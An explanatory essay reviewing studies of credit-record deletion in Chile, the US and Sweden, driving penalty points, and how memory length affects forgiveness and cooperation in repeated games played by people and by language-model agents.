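Chile's mass deletion of February 2012 changed the credit files of a fifth of all adults, enough to affect people whose files stayed the same. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) followed every bank borrower in the country from April 2009 to 2014, using data that included the deleted defaults, which lenders could no longer see.

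Press reports described the law as relief for people who had fallen into debt after the February 2010 earthquake. The law covered 84 per cent of bank borrowers in default.

Banks could still see whether an applicant had defaulted on a bank loan, because Chile's banking regulator collects data on bank loans and shows them only to banks. They could no longer see unpaid debts to department stores, unpaid utility bills or bounced cheques, which made up about 15 per cent of the deleted defaults by value. Department stores, which lend to more Chileans than banks do, could no longer see any of the deleted defaults.

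### Who looked safer and who looked riskier

To find out whom the deletion affected, Liberman and colleagues predicted each borrower's chance of falling further behind on bank debts in the next six months, once with the bureau's default data and once without. Both predictions used the same other information, such as past borrowing, current debts and gender. The economists had no access to the banks' own models, so they substituted a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on data from December 2009 so that the predictions would not reflect anyone's response to the law.

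Without the default data, predicted risk fell for 95 per cent of people with a default, and the average drop was 32 per cent. It rose for 89 per cent of people without a default, by 29 per cent on average.

In the six months after the deletion, borrowing by people with defaults rose by 46 per cent relative to borrowing by people without them. This comparison, like those in most earlier studies, can't show whether total lending rose or fell.

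Liberman and colleagues therefore grouped borrowers by how much leaving out the default data changed their predicted risk. Predicted risk fell by at least 15 per cent in one group and rose by at least 15 per cent in another. The economists treated the remaining borrowers, whose predicted risk changed by less, as unaffected, and compared the other two groups with them before and after the deletion.

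| | Now looked safer | Now looked riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 608,000 | 2.1 million |
| Change in predicted risk | −29% | +22% |
| Average new borrowing in six months, before | 141,000 pesos | 215,000 pesos |
| Change in new borrowing | +11.8% | −6.4% |
| Change for the whole group | +10 billion pesos | −30 billion pesos |

Total borrowing by the two groups fell by 3.5 per cent, or about $40 million over six months, so banks did not just move a fixed sum from one group to the other. Borrowing by the group that looked safer responded more strongly to a given change in predicted risk, but the group that looked riskier was larger and had been borrowing more.

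The estimate of the total is right only if the deletion left the third group's borrowing unchanged. Liberman and colleagues tested this by comparing people in that group whose defaults were just below and just above the law's limit of 2.5 million pesos. Those just below the limit, whose defaults were deleted, borrowed no more afterwards than those just above it, whose defaults stayed on record. This is reassuring, but the test would not detect a change that affected both sides equally. For example, if banks moved some of their lending to the third group, the total fell by less than 3.5 per cent.

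Interest rates support the same conclusion as the borrowing figures. The median rate on small consumer loans rose from 26 per cent by 5.3 percentage points after the deletion, and reached almost 35 per cent within a year. Rates on large loans did not change. The data on individuals do not include interest rates, so they cannot show how much more any particular borrower paid.

### Who paid for the deletion

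Almost nobody who now looked riskier had a default. Those who lost most otherwise resembled the people the law was supposed to help. They tended to be poorer, to borrow small amounts and not to own a home. When a bank has years of data on someone with a mortgage, removing department-store defaults from the record changes its assessment very little. For an applicant with only a small loan, a clean bureau file may be the best evidence in her favour, and after the deletion it was much weaker evidence.

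Only about a quarter of the borrowers in both the most helped tenth and the most harmed tenth came from well-off backgrounds. Among people whose predicted risk rose only slightly, the share was more than 60 per cent. Liberman and colleagues also found that total borrowing fell by 4.2 per cent among lower-income Chileans, more than it fell overall, because those without defaults lost more credit than those with defaults gained.

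Opponents of time limits in the US Congress had feared this kind of subsidy, and in Chile many of the people who paid it were poor.

Liberman and colleagues then used their method to predict the effects of two other deletions. If the 2012 law had also hidden bank defaults from banks, it would have increased both the gains of the people it helped and the losses of those it hurt. If banks could not see an applicant's gender, predicted risk would rise mainly for women.

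### Counting the loss

A fall in borrowing is not necessarily bad, because the people who borrowed more might have valued their loans much more than the people who borrowed less. To account for this, Liberman and colleagues estimated the change in surplus, which is what a loan is worth to the borrower minus what it costs the lender.

Their model has one market for safer borrowers and another for riskier ones, and competition in both makes lenders charge their average cost. Both markets have adverse selection even before the deletion, so some of the safer people in each go without loans that would have been worth more than they cost. Deletion merges the two markets, so both groups face the same interest rate. The safer borrowers pay more than before, and more of them drop out. The riskier ones pay less, which brings back some people whose loans are worth making but may also attract others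 whose loans cost more than they are worth.

In the main estimate, the chance of a new default within six months is 2.9 per cent in the safer market, 6.9 per cent in the riskier one and 3.5 per cent when the two are merged. The surplus lost is measured against a market that makes every worthwhile loan and no others. Merging more than doubles this loss among safer borrowers and cuts it by 73 per cent among riskier ones, for an overall rise of 66 per cent. The 66 per cent is the growth in an existing loss, not the share of the benefits of borrowing that disappeared.

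This calculation is much less secure than the finding that borrowing fell. Liberman and colleagues' estimates are statistically consistent with no adverse selection within either market. The increase in the loss shrinks from 66 to 42 per cent if they count defaults over a year instead of six months. The result also depends on how far interest rates exceed the cost of lending, because people who borrow at a high rate must value their loans highly. If lenders charged safer borrowers 50 per cent above cost and riskier ones 100 per cent, the deletion would leave surplus unchanged. At much higher markups it would raise surplus slightly.

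Such markups are plausible. The model treats the chance of a new default as the lender's only cost. That chance is a few per cent over six months, while the median small loan cost borrowers 26 per cent a year. Part of the difference covers other costs, such as raising the money and running the bank, but nobody outside the banks knows how much.

Liberman and colleagues also leave out any gains in employment and the value of a fresh start as insurance against bad luck. They describe their result as the cost of providing such benefits through the credit market. A reader who thinks the benefits outweigh that cost could accept the estimate and still support the law.

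### American public records and car loans

In 2017, credit bureaus in the United States removed civil judgments and many tax liens from credit files, which provides a second test. Fulford and Nagypál (2020), in *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, study both the people who lost a record and those who never had one. A year after losing a record, people were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6 per cent.

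Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from those in parts of the market where many borrowers had one to those in parts where few did. An invented example shows why. Suppose people with a judgment default 20 per cent of the time and otherwise similar people without one default 5 per cent of the time. If one person in a hundred has a judgment, hiding it raises the lender's estimate of everyone else's default rate from 5 to 5.15 per cent. If one in five has a judgment, the estimate rises to 8 per cent. A clean file therefore helps a borrower most when many similar borrowers have judgments, and that borrower loses most when judgments are hidden. As in Chile, the people harmed resembled those who benefited.

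Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022), in *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about the routine removal of old bankruptcy flags in the United States. In TransUnion data on car loans, removing a flag raised a person's credit score by 17 points, lowered the interest rate on new loans by 0.226 percentage points and increased borrowing by $18. They estimate that flag removal transfers about $19 million a year to former bankrupts in the car loan market and destroys about $598,000 of surplus, or 3 cents for each dollar transferred.

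The loss is small because a lower price mostly benefits people who would have borrowed anyway. Suppose 1,000 former bankrupts have car loans priced at cost, and removing their flags saves each of them $20. Other borrowers pay for this $20,000 gain. The lower price also attracts ten new borrowers, who value their loans at $10 less than cost on average, so society loses $100. If the saving were $40, the transfer would double to $40,000, but the loss would quadruple to $400, because there would be 20 new borrowers who valued their loans at $20 less than cost on average. There is a similar loss among the borrowers who pay more, a few of whom give up worthwhile loans.

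The Chilean and American estimates conflict less than they seem to. The Chilean figure of 66 per cent measures the growth of an existing loss, while the American figure of 3 cents measures the loss per dollar transferred, so the two can't be compared directly. The loss also grows with the square of the price change. Rates on small loans in Chile rose by more than five percentage points, while the American flags moved rates by less than a quarter of a point.

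The two studies also disagree about how well the market worked before the flags came off. Jansen and colleagues assume in their main model that lending to each group was efficient, and they find little evidence of adverse selection in car loans. A small price change then does little harm, because the first loans to disappear are worth barely more than they cost. In the Chilean model, lending to safer borrowers was already too low, so even a small price rise does real damage by eliminating loans worth clearly more than they cost.

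Removing a few old flags at a time therefore seems to cost little, while hiding millions of recent defaults at once seems costly. The American estimate still leaves out some costs. It measures a former bankrupt's gain by what she is willing to pay for a loan, which overstates the benefit if she borrows more than she can manage. Like Elul and Gottardi's model, it also counts a dollar the same whoever receives it.

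Both studies rely on data from companies with an interest in the subject. TransUnion had the right to review the American study before release. One of the economists behind the Chilean study worked for the country's banking association, which owns the bureau that supplied the data.

### What Swedish lenders and borrowers did

The Chilean estimates leave out moral hazard, on the grounds that people had already defaulted when the law was announced. But Chile had made a similar deletion in 2002, so some borrowers may have hoped for another. Three years after the 2012 deletion, almost as many people had a reported default as before it. New defaults would have replaced some of the deleted ones anyway, so this doesn't show that people had become less careful.

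In October 2003, Sweden cut the average time that arrears stay visible from about three and a half years to exactly three. Because the reform was permanent, it should have changed what borrowers expected. Bos and Nakamura studied its effects on lenders and borrowers, using a random sample of 15,683 people and a larger sample of 132,358 people who had used pawnshops.

If nobody had changed their behaviour, the number of arrears on file would have fallen by about 14 per cent. More past defaulters would then have had clean files, so lenders had a reason to be more careful, and they seem to have been. After the government announced the change in March 2003, the average risk score of people who got loans improved, while the average for applicants stayed about the same.

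The tightening was small, however. In the second-riskiest fifth of successful applicants, the estimated chance of default averaged about 2.3 per cent and fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points. The riskiest fifth showed a larger fall, but it mostly disappears when Bos and Nakamura compare loans to the same individuals. They also had no comparison group of lenders unaffected by the reform, so other changes in the economy could explain part of the result.

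Defaults across the population did not rise. In the random sample, about 2.7 per cent of people received a new arrear in any two-month period, and the rate was 0.4 percentage points lower under the new rule. Bos and Nakamura suggest that tighter lending kept some risky people from borrowing and made a clean file more valuable to everyone else. They also think few people knew about the reform. If so, the absence of a rise is weak evidence of how people would behave if they knew that a flag would disappear sooner.

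The people most likely to know were those whose flags had come off after exactly three years. Bos and Nakamura compared them with people who had defaulted a year earlier and whose flags had stayed on for about three years and five months. In the pawnshop sample, the three-year group was about 15 per cent more likely to default again in any given period over the next two years. The random sample had only 263 such people, too few to show a clear difference.

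Bos and Nakamura interpret this as weaker deterrence, but that requires assuming that people judged how long their next flag would last by how long the previous one had. By then, a new default would put anyone on file for exactly three years, so the two groups otherwise had the same reason to repay. The assumption may be right, since few people read credit-reporting laws.

Bos and Nakamura also mention a simpler explanation. To get a clean file, a person in the second group had to go five months longer without a new arrear. Some of those who would have defaulted again did so during those months and dropped out of the comparison. The people who remained were safer on average, even if the length of a flag deterred nobody. The result suggests that shorter flags may give riskier people clean files, but it is weak evidence about deterrence.

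### Why shorter retention might still be better

Bos and Nakamura say they cannot rule out that the shorter period was optimal. They rely on Elul and Gottardi's model, in which more forgetting can raise welfare only if more people have clean files, more people get credit and total credit increases. In Sweden, the share of people with an arrear fell to a new low, and unsecured lending grew. The reform therefore met the model's conditions, but that is not enough to show that welfare rose. Bos and Nakamura would need to weigh the cost of extra defaults against the value of extra credit, which they cannot do with their data.

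The test was also fairly easy to pass, because the share of people with arrears was already falling and lending already rising before the reform. Bos and Nakamura suggest that countries with very short or very long retention periods might gain by moving towards the middle. Sweden cut about six months from a period of three and a half years, so its experience is little evidence either way.

Bos and Nakamura's earlier drafts examined the effect of a longer wait for removal rather than a shorter one. In the 2012 draft, they reported that the longer wait seemed to make people less likely to default again. In the random sample reported in the April 2013 draft, 18 per cent of the 125 people with the longer wait had defaulted again two years after removal, compared with 27 per cent of the 137 with the shorter one. The difference appeared only in the second year, and with groups this small it could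 be due to chance. For the 2014 version, they chose a comparison group that had defaulted at the same time of year, and added the pawnshop borrowers and the evidence on lenders.

The 2013 draft presented deletion more favorably, mainly because most people in both groups did not default again. It also reported that credit scores predicted later defaults better just after a flag came off than just before, and that people with newly clean files defaulted less than others with the same score. If these findings are right, the old arrears were making scores less accurate, and deleting them did not harm other borrowers.

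Dobbie and colleagues found the opposite in the United States, where people with a hidden bankruptcy flag missed more payments than others with the same credit score. The difference may be real, since a Swedish arrear, unlike a bankruptcy, can come from a forgotten bill. But the Swedish test used a small sample, and the 2014 version does not repeat it.

### Drivers with points on their licence

Credit studies provide little evidence on deterrence, so penalty points systems for drivers are a useful second source. Drivers get points for offences such as speeding, the points expire on known dates, and a driver who reaches a limit loses the licence. The authorities impose this penalty, so it doesn't depend on whether a lender finds it profitable to refuse credit.

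Suppose each offence brings three points and a driver loses her licence at twelve. She gets caught at random, once every two years on average, and none of her points will lapse in the coming year.

| Points now | Chance of losing the licence within a year | Increase if she commits one more offence today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1 percentage point |
| 3 | 1.4% | 8 percentage points |
| 6 | 9% | 30 percentage points |
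| 9 | 39% | 61 percentage points |

The threat of losing a driving licence barely affects a driver with no points but gives a driver with nine points a strong reason to slow down. A points system with a high limit therefore deters repeat offences much more than first ones. A credit flag works differently because a first default can do most of the damage to a borrower's file.

When three points lapse, the driver moves up one row of the table and has less reason to be careful. She may start to relax before that date. If she has six points and three lapse tomorrow, an offence today will leave her with six tomorrow, the same as a driver who has only three points now, so the old points barely matter. But if she has nine points, she will lose her licence immediately if she commits an offence today, so she should stay careful until the last day. Bhaskar and Thomas's borrowers face a similar situation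 when an old default is about to expire.

This is difficult to test with real drivers because reckless drivers collect more points, so a simple comparison could make points look useless or even harmful. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (2011), Dionne, Pinquet, Maurice and Vanasse studied drivers in Quebec, where points lapse after two years. They concluded that drivers became more careful as accumulating points brought them closer to losing their licences. This implies that drivers should become less careful as their points lapse, though not necessarily by the same amount.

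The same study found that traffic offences fell by 15 per cent after Quebec's public insurer began in 1992 to charge higher premiums to drivers with more points. This is better evidence about deterrence than the credit studies provide, because the new charge gave drivers a reason to avoid points before they had any. It shows that people respond to the expected cost of a record, but not how much their behaviour would change if the record lasted a year less. Drivers can also slow down whenever they choose, while a borrower who has lost her job may be unable to repay, however long the flag would last.

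## Retaliation and short memory in models and experiments with people

When a lender turns away a borrower flagged for default, the refusal doesn't go on anybody's record, and the flag eventually expires if she doesn't default again. In a conflict, though, the usual way to punish an attack is to attack back, which the other side counts as a new offence. Each side's record then justifies the other's next attack, and the latest entry is always too recent to have expired.

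### How one mistake echoes

Studies of retaliation often use a repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3 each | Ann 0, Ben 5 |
| Ann defects | Ann 5, Ben 0 | 1 each |

The best-known way to play is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did in the round before. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate for ever if neither makes a mistake. Suppose Ann defects by accident in round 2:

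| Round | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects |

Ben copies Ann's mistake, Ann copies Ben's retaliation, and they take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Another mistake can restore cooperation, but it can also make both defect at once, and then they get 1 each per round until someone makes another mistake. If mistakes are equally likely in either direction, the players cooperate half the time in the long run and average 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

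Deleting old offences cannot stop this echo, because neither player looks back more than one round. It doesn't help players with longer memories either. Suppose Ann and Ben each cooperate only if the other has not defected in the last ten rounds. Ann defects by mistake, so Ben defects in the next round. In the round after, each sees a defection by the other, so both defect, and every later round adds a new defection to both records. Cutting the history length from ten rounds to two would not end this grudge lock-in.

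Expiry would help if Ann and Ben stopped dealing with each other for a while instead of defecting, because both records would clear. It would also help if the record left out defections made in retaliation for an earlier one. Ben would punish Ann for ten rounds, Ann would keep cooperating, and her one offence would expire. But whoever keeps such a record has to know who defected first.

### Forgiving one defection in three

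A player can also end a cycle of retaliation by letting some defections go unpunished. A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after his partner cooperates, and sometimes cooperates after a defection. If he forgives too often, his partner will take advantage of him.

Suppose Ben forgives each defection with probability *q*, and Ann considers defecting once on purpose before going back to cooperation. She gains 5 − 3 = 2 in that round. In the next round, Ben retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and she gets 0 instead of 3. The defection doesn't pay if

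2 ≤ 3(1 − *q*), which means *q* ≤ 1/3.

Ann could also defect in every round. She would then get 5 when Ben forgives her and 1 when he doesn't, an average of 1 + 4*q*. That is more than 3 only if *q* is above a half, so the limit of one third already rules it out. Ben can therefore forgive up to one defection in three without giving Ann a reason to defect. He has to choose at random which ones to forgive, though, because Ann would time her defections to match any pattern she could predict.

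The calculation assumes that the players are patient. If each round counts for 0.9 of the one before, Ann loses only 2.7(1 − *q*) to the retaliation in today's terms, and the limit falls to about 26 per cent. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) gives a general formula for games in which a player who cooperates gives up *c* and the partner gains *b*. If each round counts for *δ* of the one before, the limit is 1 − *c*/(*δb*), so players can forgive more when *b* is larger relative to *c*.

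When *q*, the chance that a generous tit-for-tat player forgives a defection, is one third, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average, and only about one mistake in eight leads to five or more. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, two generous players cooperate about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two ordinary tit-for-tat players.

A record system could make ordinary tit-for-tat players behave in the same way by randomly deleting a third of defections before the partner saw them. Deleting them later would be useless, because the partner would already have retaliated. Li and Lukyanov found that this kind of early deletion only does harm, but nobody in their model gets a stigma by mistake.

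### Feuds that nobody can trace

Ann and Ben retaliate by rule, without considering what a defection reveals about the other player. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, model two groups that do consider what an attack reveals. In each period, a new representative of one group responds to the other group's last act and then acts towards the other group's next representative. A group may be hostile by nature and always attack. Otherwise, it prefers peace if the other group is peaceful and aggression if the other is aggressive. Peaceful acts sometimes look like attacks, and representatives see only how the most recent act looked.

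A representative who sees an apparent attack fights back and passes the conflict on. Later representatives know there is a conflict, but not who started it or when.

In an invented example, each group initially believes there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is hostile, and 2 per cent of peaceful acts look like attacks. Peace is worth 3 to each group, mutual aggression is worth 1, and a group that offers peace but meets aggression gets 0. Offering peace is worthwhile if the chance that the other group is hostile is no more than 66 per cent.

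| Period | Chance that two peaceful groups are in conflict | Chance that the other group is hostile, given conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 93% |
| 3 | 6% | 81% |
| 5 | 10% | 72% |
| 7 | 13% | 65% |

An attack in period 1 is strong evidence of hostility, because there has been only one chance for a misreading. By period 7 there have been seven chances, and a misreading at any of them would have started a feud that was still going. Conflict is then weaker evidence of hostility, so the representative in period 7 offers peace even during a feud. If the other group is peaceful and reads the offer correctly, the feud ends. The count then restarts, and the next feud lasts until period 14 at the latest, unless somebody misreads the peace offer made then.

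If the representatives don't know what period it is, they can't time their offers like this. Instead, everyone who sees an attack offers peace with a fixed probability, about 14 per cent with the numbers above. This resembles generous tit-for-tat, except that the representatives offer peace because they are unsure what the attack means.

Clearer perception doesn't always reduce conflict. When peaceful acts rarely look like attacks, feuds start less often but last longer, because each apparent attack is more convincing. In the example, two peaceful groups still spend about 6 per cent of their time in conflict as misreadings become vanishingly rare. That share would be 28 per cent if each group had started with a 50 per cent suspicion of the other. It falls to zero only if the initial suspicion also disappears.

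Erasing the record of how a conflict began can make the conflict last longer, even though feuds in the model end once the evidence has lost its force. The model's representatives see almost no records, yet they still fight for several periods. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that a group that learned it had started the feud would offer peace at once, because it would know that the other side was only responding.

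Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that feuds still start and end when each representative sees a longer record, covering any fixed number of recent acts, but they don't work out whether the feuds become shorter. They also let groups remember the dates of a limited number of old grievances, such as massacres, however long ago these happened. Groups still try peace repeatedly, so in this model a lasting memory of old wrongs doesn't prevent reconciliation.

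The model cannot show how erasing records would affect deterrence, because nobody in it gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour and each representative acts only once. It also assumes that people draw the correct conclusions from what they see. Real groups may have history books and still disagree about who started a war.

The historical evidence for the model is illustrative. In Colombia, for example, the murder of a Liberal leader in 1948 led to riots. Conservatives took the riots for a Liberal move against them, and the civil war that followed ended in a power-sharing agreement in 1957. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that only serious empirical work can show whether their mechanism explains how such conflicts end. An earlier version, *Cycles of Distrust* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2012), applies the same reasoning to breakdowns of trade between groups.

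### How much history people use

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, controlled how much history people could see. They put 368 students in Beijing into groups of eight to play 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with partners reassigned within the group each round. Before choosing, students saw either no history or what they and their partner had done in their last one, two, three or four meetings, depending on the session. They could not recognise their partners, so they had no other way to know the history.

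Cooperation fell to about 10 per cent with no history, but eventually rose above 50 per cent with any amount of history. Students who saw two meetings cooperated most over the second half of the experiment, at about 60 per cent.

The benefit of seeing some history is clear, but the peak at two meetings is less certain. Ma and colleagues report significant differences only between two meetings and none, and between two and four. There were only about nine groups per condition, so the best number could easily be one or three.

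In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, students who saw more past meetings on the screen were less likely to defect when those meetings showed only cooperation. But when the meetings showed only defection, students who saw two to four were less likely to try cooperating again than those who saw one. The researchers conclude that a longer memory makes cooperation harder to rebuild.

That comparison is imperfect because a pair with four defections in a row on the screen had been stuck for some time, while a pair with one may have only just stopped cooperating. Some of the difference may therefore come from how bad the relationship already was, rather than from how much of its history the students could see.

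The rule that most students seem to have followed does give a reason to expect such an effect, though. Ma and colleagues classify 70 to 80 per cent of them as cooperating when the partner had mostly cooperated at the meetings shown. Suppose a student follows this rule strictly and cooperates in a tie:

| Meetings shown | Response to a single defection | Cooperative moves needed to win the student back after a long conflict |
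|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retaliates | 1 |
| 2 | Lets it pass | 1 |
| 3 | Lets it pass | 2 |
| 4 | Lets it pass | 2 |

A student who sees two meetings can overlook a single lapse and still respond quickly when the other student tries to restore cooperation. When students see three or four meetings, whoever wants to end the conflict must cooperate twice before the other cooperates in return. Ma and colleagues explain the peak similarly, as a balance between steadier cooperation and the lasting effect of bad memories. Their mathematical model fits the results well, but they chose its two free parameters to match the cooperation rates, so the fit is weak support for the explanation.

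### Leniency needs a memory

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied what people do when a defection may be an accident. They had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for about eight rounds per partner. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained between 3 and 8, depending on the session. In most sessions, the computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice but not when it had reversed their partner's, so, unlike the students in Beijing, they could not be sure what their partner had chosen.

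With the largest benefit, the error rate affected how people reacted to a defection:

| Choices reversed | Cooperated after the partner's first defection | Went back to cooperating after punishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% |

Fudenberg and colleagues call the behaviour in the middle column "leniency". Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error.

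Leniency of this kind requires looking back more than one round. A player who sees only the last round cannot tell a partner's first defection from the fifth, so the best she can do is forgive at random. A player who sees two rounds can ignore an isolated defection and punish two in a row. If one choice in eight goes wrong, a partner who always means to cooperate has a 12.5 per cent chance of defecting in a given round, but only a 1.6 per cent chance of defecting in both of two given rounds. Two defections in a row are therefore much better evidence of bad intent than one.

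Fudenberg and colleagues used people's choices to estimate which strategies they were following. About two-thirds of the players in games with errors used strategies that look back more than one round, compared with about a quarter in games without errors. A common strategy of this kind was tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The researchers also checked whether these players were instead forgiving at random, as in generous tit-for-tat, and concluded that most were not.

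Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that does well in some evolutionary models. A player using it cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the last round. If both players use it, a mistake leads to one round of mutual defection, after which they cooperate again. The strategy requires remembering only one round, but it also requires cooperating with someone who has just defected, which the researchers suspected most people would find odd.

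Lenient strategies earned good payoffs when the benefit of cooperating was at least twice its cost. When the benefit was only one and a half times the cost, always defecting was the most common strategy and earned the most. A player who defects every other round can exploit a lenient strategy such as tit-for-two-tats indefinitely, because this never triggers retaliation. Hardly anyone seems to have tried this, but people who played for longer might learn to.

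Players can be lenient without being forgiving. When the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, an estimated 53 per cent of players used strategies that never return to cooperation after enough bad rounds, and most of these players waited for two or three bad rounds in a row before giving up. When the benefit was four times the cost, only 20 per cent used such strategies, so people were less prone to grudge lock-in when they had more to lose from it. However, because the games lasted only about eight rounds, the estimates can't distinguish a permanent grudge from a long punishment.

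FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

The Harvard and Beijing results are compatible. A longer history helps people tell an accident from a habit, which matters more when there are many accidents. The experimenters in Beijing added none, so a defection there was usually deliberate, and a longer history helped less. Tit-for-two-tats also needs only two rounds of history, the number at which the Beijing students cooperated most. But Fudenberg and colleagues didn't vary how much players could remember, so their results don't show that cooperation would keep rising with longer records.

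### What to forget when memory is limited

In these experiments, a shorter history hides good and bad acts alike. Cinar and Bingol (2019), in *Getting recommendation is not always better*, simulated agents that must choose whom to forget when their memory is full and they meet a new opponent. Half of the 100 agents cooperate 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. An agent refuses to play with anyone it remembers as a defector but has to play with strangers.

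Agents do best by forgetting cooperators first. Cooperative agents then need to remember only about 30 per cent of the population to earn more than the average, compared with more than half if they forget at random or forget defectors first. Forgetting a cooperator does little harm, because an agent will play with a stranger anyway, but forgetting a defector exposes the agent to being cheated again. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo argue for long bad records and short good ones for a different reason, which is to keep the pool of strangers worth trading with.

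The simulation is a poor guide to how long bad records should last. Its defectors never reform, and its agents refuse to play with them instead of retaliating, so no feud can start. An agent therefore loses little by remembering a defector forever.

Even when longer memories would be better for everyone, players may not choose them. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, simulated pairs who adjust their strategies by trial and error. Some players remember both their own last move and their partner's, while others remember only their partner's. When cooperating gives the partner twice what it costs, the average payoffs are:

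| | Partner remembers both moves | Partner remembers one move |
|---|---|---|
| Player remembers both moves | 0.135 | 0.091 |
| Player remembers one move | 0.142 | 0.114 |

The choice of memory can itself be a prisoner's dilemma. A player earns more with the shorter memory whichever memory the partner has, but two players with short memories earn less than two with longer ones. This depends on the stakes: when cooperating gives the partner five times what the cooperator gives up, a player whose partner remembers both moves does better by remembering both as well.

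Players also need to remember how well their strategies have worked. Glynatsi and colleagues simulated a population in which players copy the strategies of others who seem to be doing better. When players judged success by average payoffs over all their games, they cooperated 52 per cent of the time if the benefit of cooperating was three times the cost, and 98 per cent if it was ten times. When they judged only by the last round's payoff, these figures fell to 37 and 51 per cent.

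The reason is that forgiveness can make defection look profitable. A defector whose partner forgives him in the last round gets the full benefit at no cost, which is more than either player earns when both cooperate. If partners forgive more than half the time, a defector usually looks more successful than a cooperator, and others copy him. The rate of forgiveness therefore can't rise much above one half, even when the benefit is ten times the cost and players with a full memory of payoffs could forgive up to 90 per cent of defections. Cooperation mostly recovers if players remember two recent payoffs instead of one.

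## Experiments with language-model agents that remember more or less

A language model keeps no memory between answers. When one plays a repeated game, a program puts the rules and some of the earlier rounds into each prompt, and the model replies with a move. Researchers can therefore set exactly how many past rounds an agent can use. This is harder with people, who may remember rounds that are no longer on the screen.

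In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to a summary in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* by Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), GPT-4 always defected after a single defection by its partner. Another agent resumed cooperation faster in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), though in a test of only one agent and one staged betrayal. The test used a market game in which two players choose how much to produce and do best together at 3.75 each. When the experimenters raised the opponent's output to 5.625, the agent produced 5. When they cut the opponent's output to 2.5 a round later, the agent returned to 3.75.

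### Longer histories, less cooperation

Most early games lasted ten rounds or fewer, too short to show what a long record does. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran games of up to 500 rounds and let agents see between 0 and 80 past rounds. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in four games, with three runs for each combination. The agents in each game were copies of one model and kept the same partners throughout. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents to maximise their own long-run payoff, said there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, and asked for some written reasoning before each move.

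One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally among all three, so a contributor gets back only half of her own point. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2, so each wants to name a slightly lower number than the other. In the trust game, both players get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they don't, but one of them can take 20 and leave the other with nothing.

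These are some of the cooperation rates:

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
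| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 pairs of model and game as "cursed", meaning that cooperation fell as the visible history grew. They report that cooperation in the other ten stayed at 95 per cent or more at every length. This is roughly true for histories of two or more rounds, although Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, one of the ten, dipped to 90 per cent with ten rounds visible. The 18 cursed pairs also varied widely, from GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation collapsed, to Mistral-7B in the trust game, where it barely changed.

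Cooperation often fell even when agents could see only a short history. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma had already fallen to 36 per cent with five rounds visible.

In 23 of the 28 pairs, agents cooperated more with 80 rounds visible than with none, though some of the differences were tiny. With one round visible, all seven models cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, however, Gemma-3-12B never contributed with one round visible but contributed 74 per cent of the time with two.

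The ten stable pairs are weaker evidence of forgiveness than they look. Liu and colleagues argue that the stronger models notice defections in the record and cooperate despite them. Their evidence is that the models' written reasoning often mentions defection. But in most of these pairs the agents cooperated in practically every round, so the record contained hardly any defections to forgive. An agent can also mention defection simply because it is considering defecting.

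### Why old rounds made a difference

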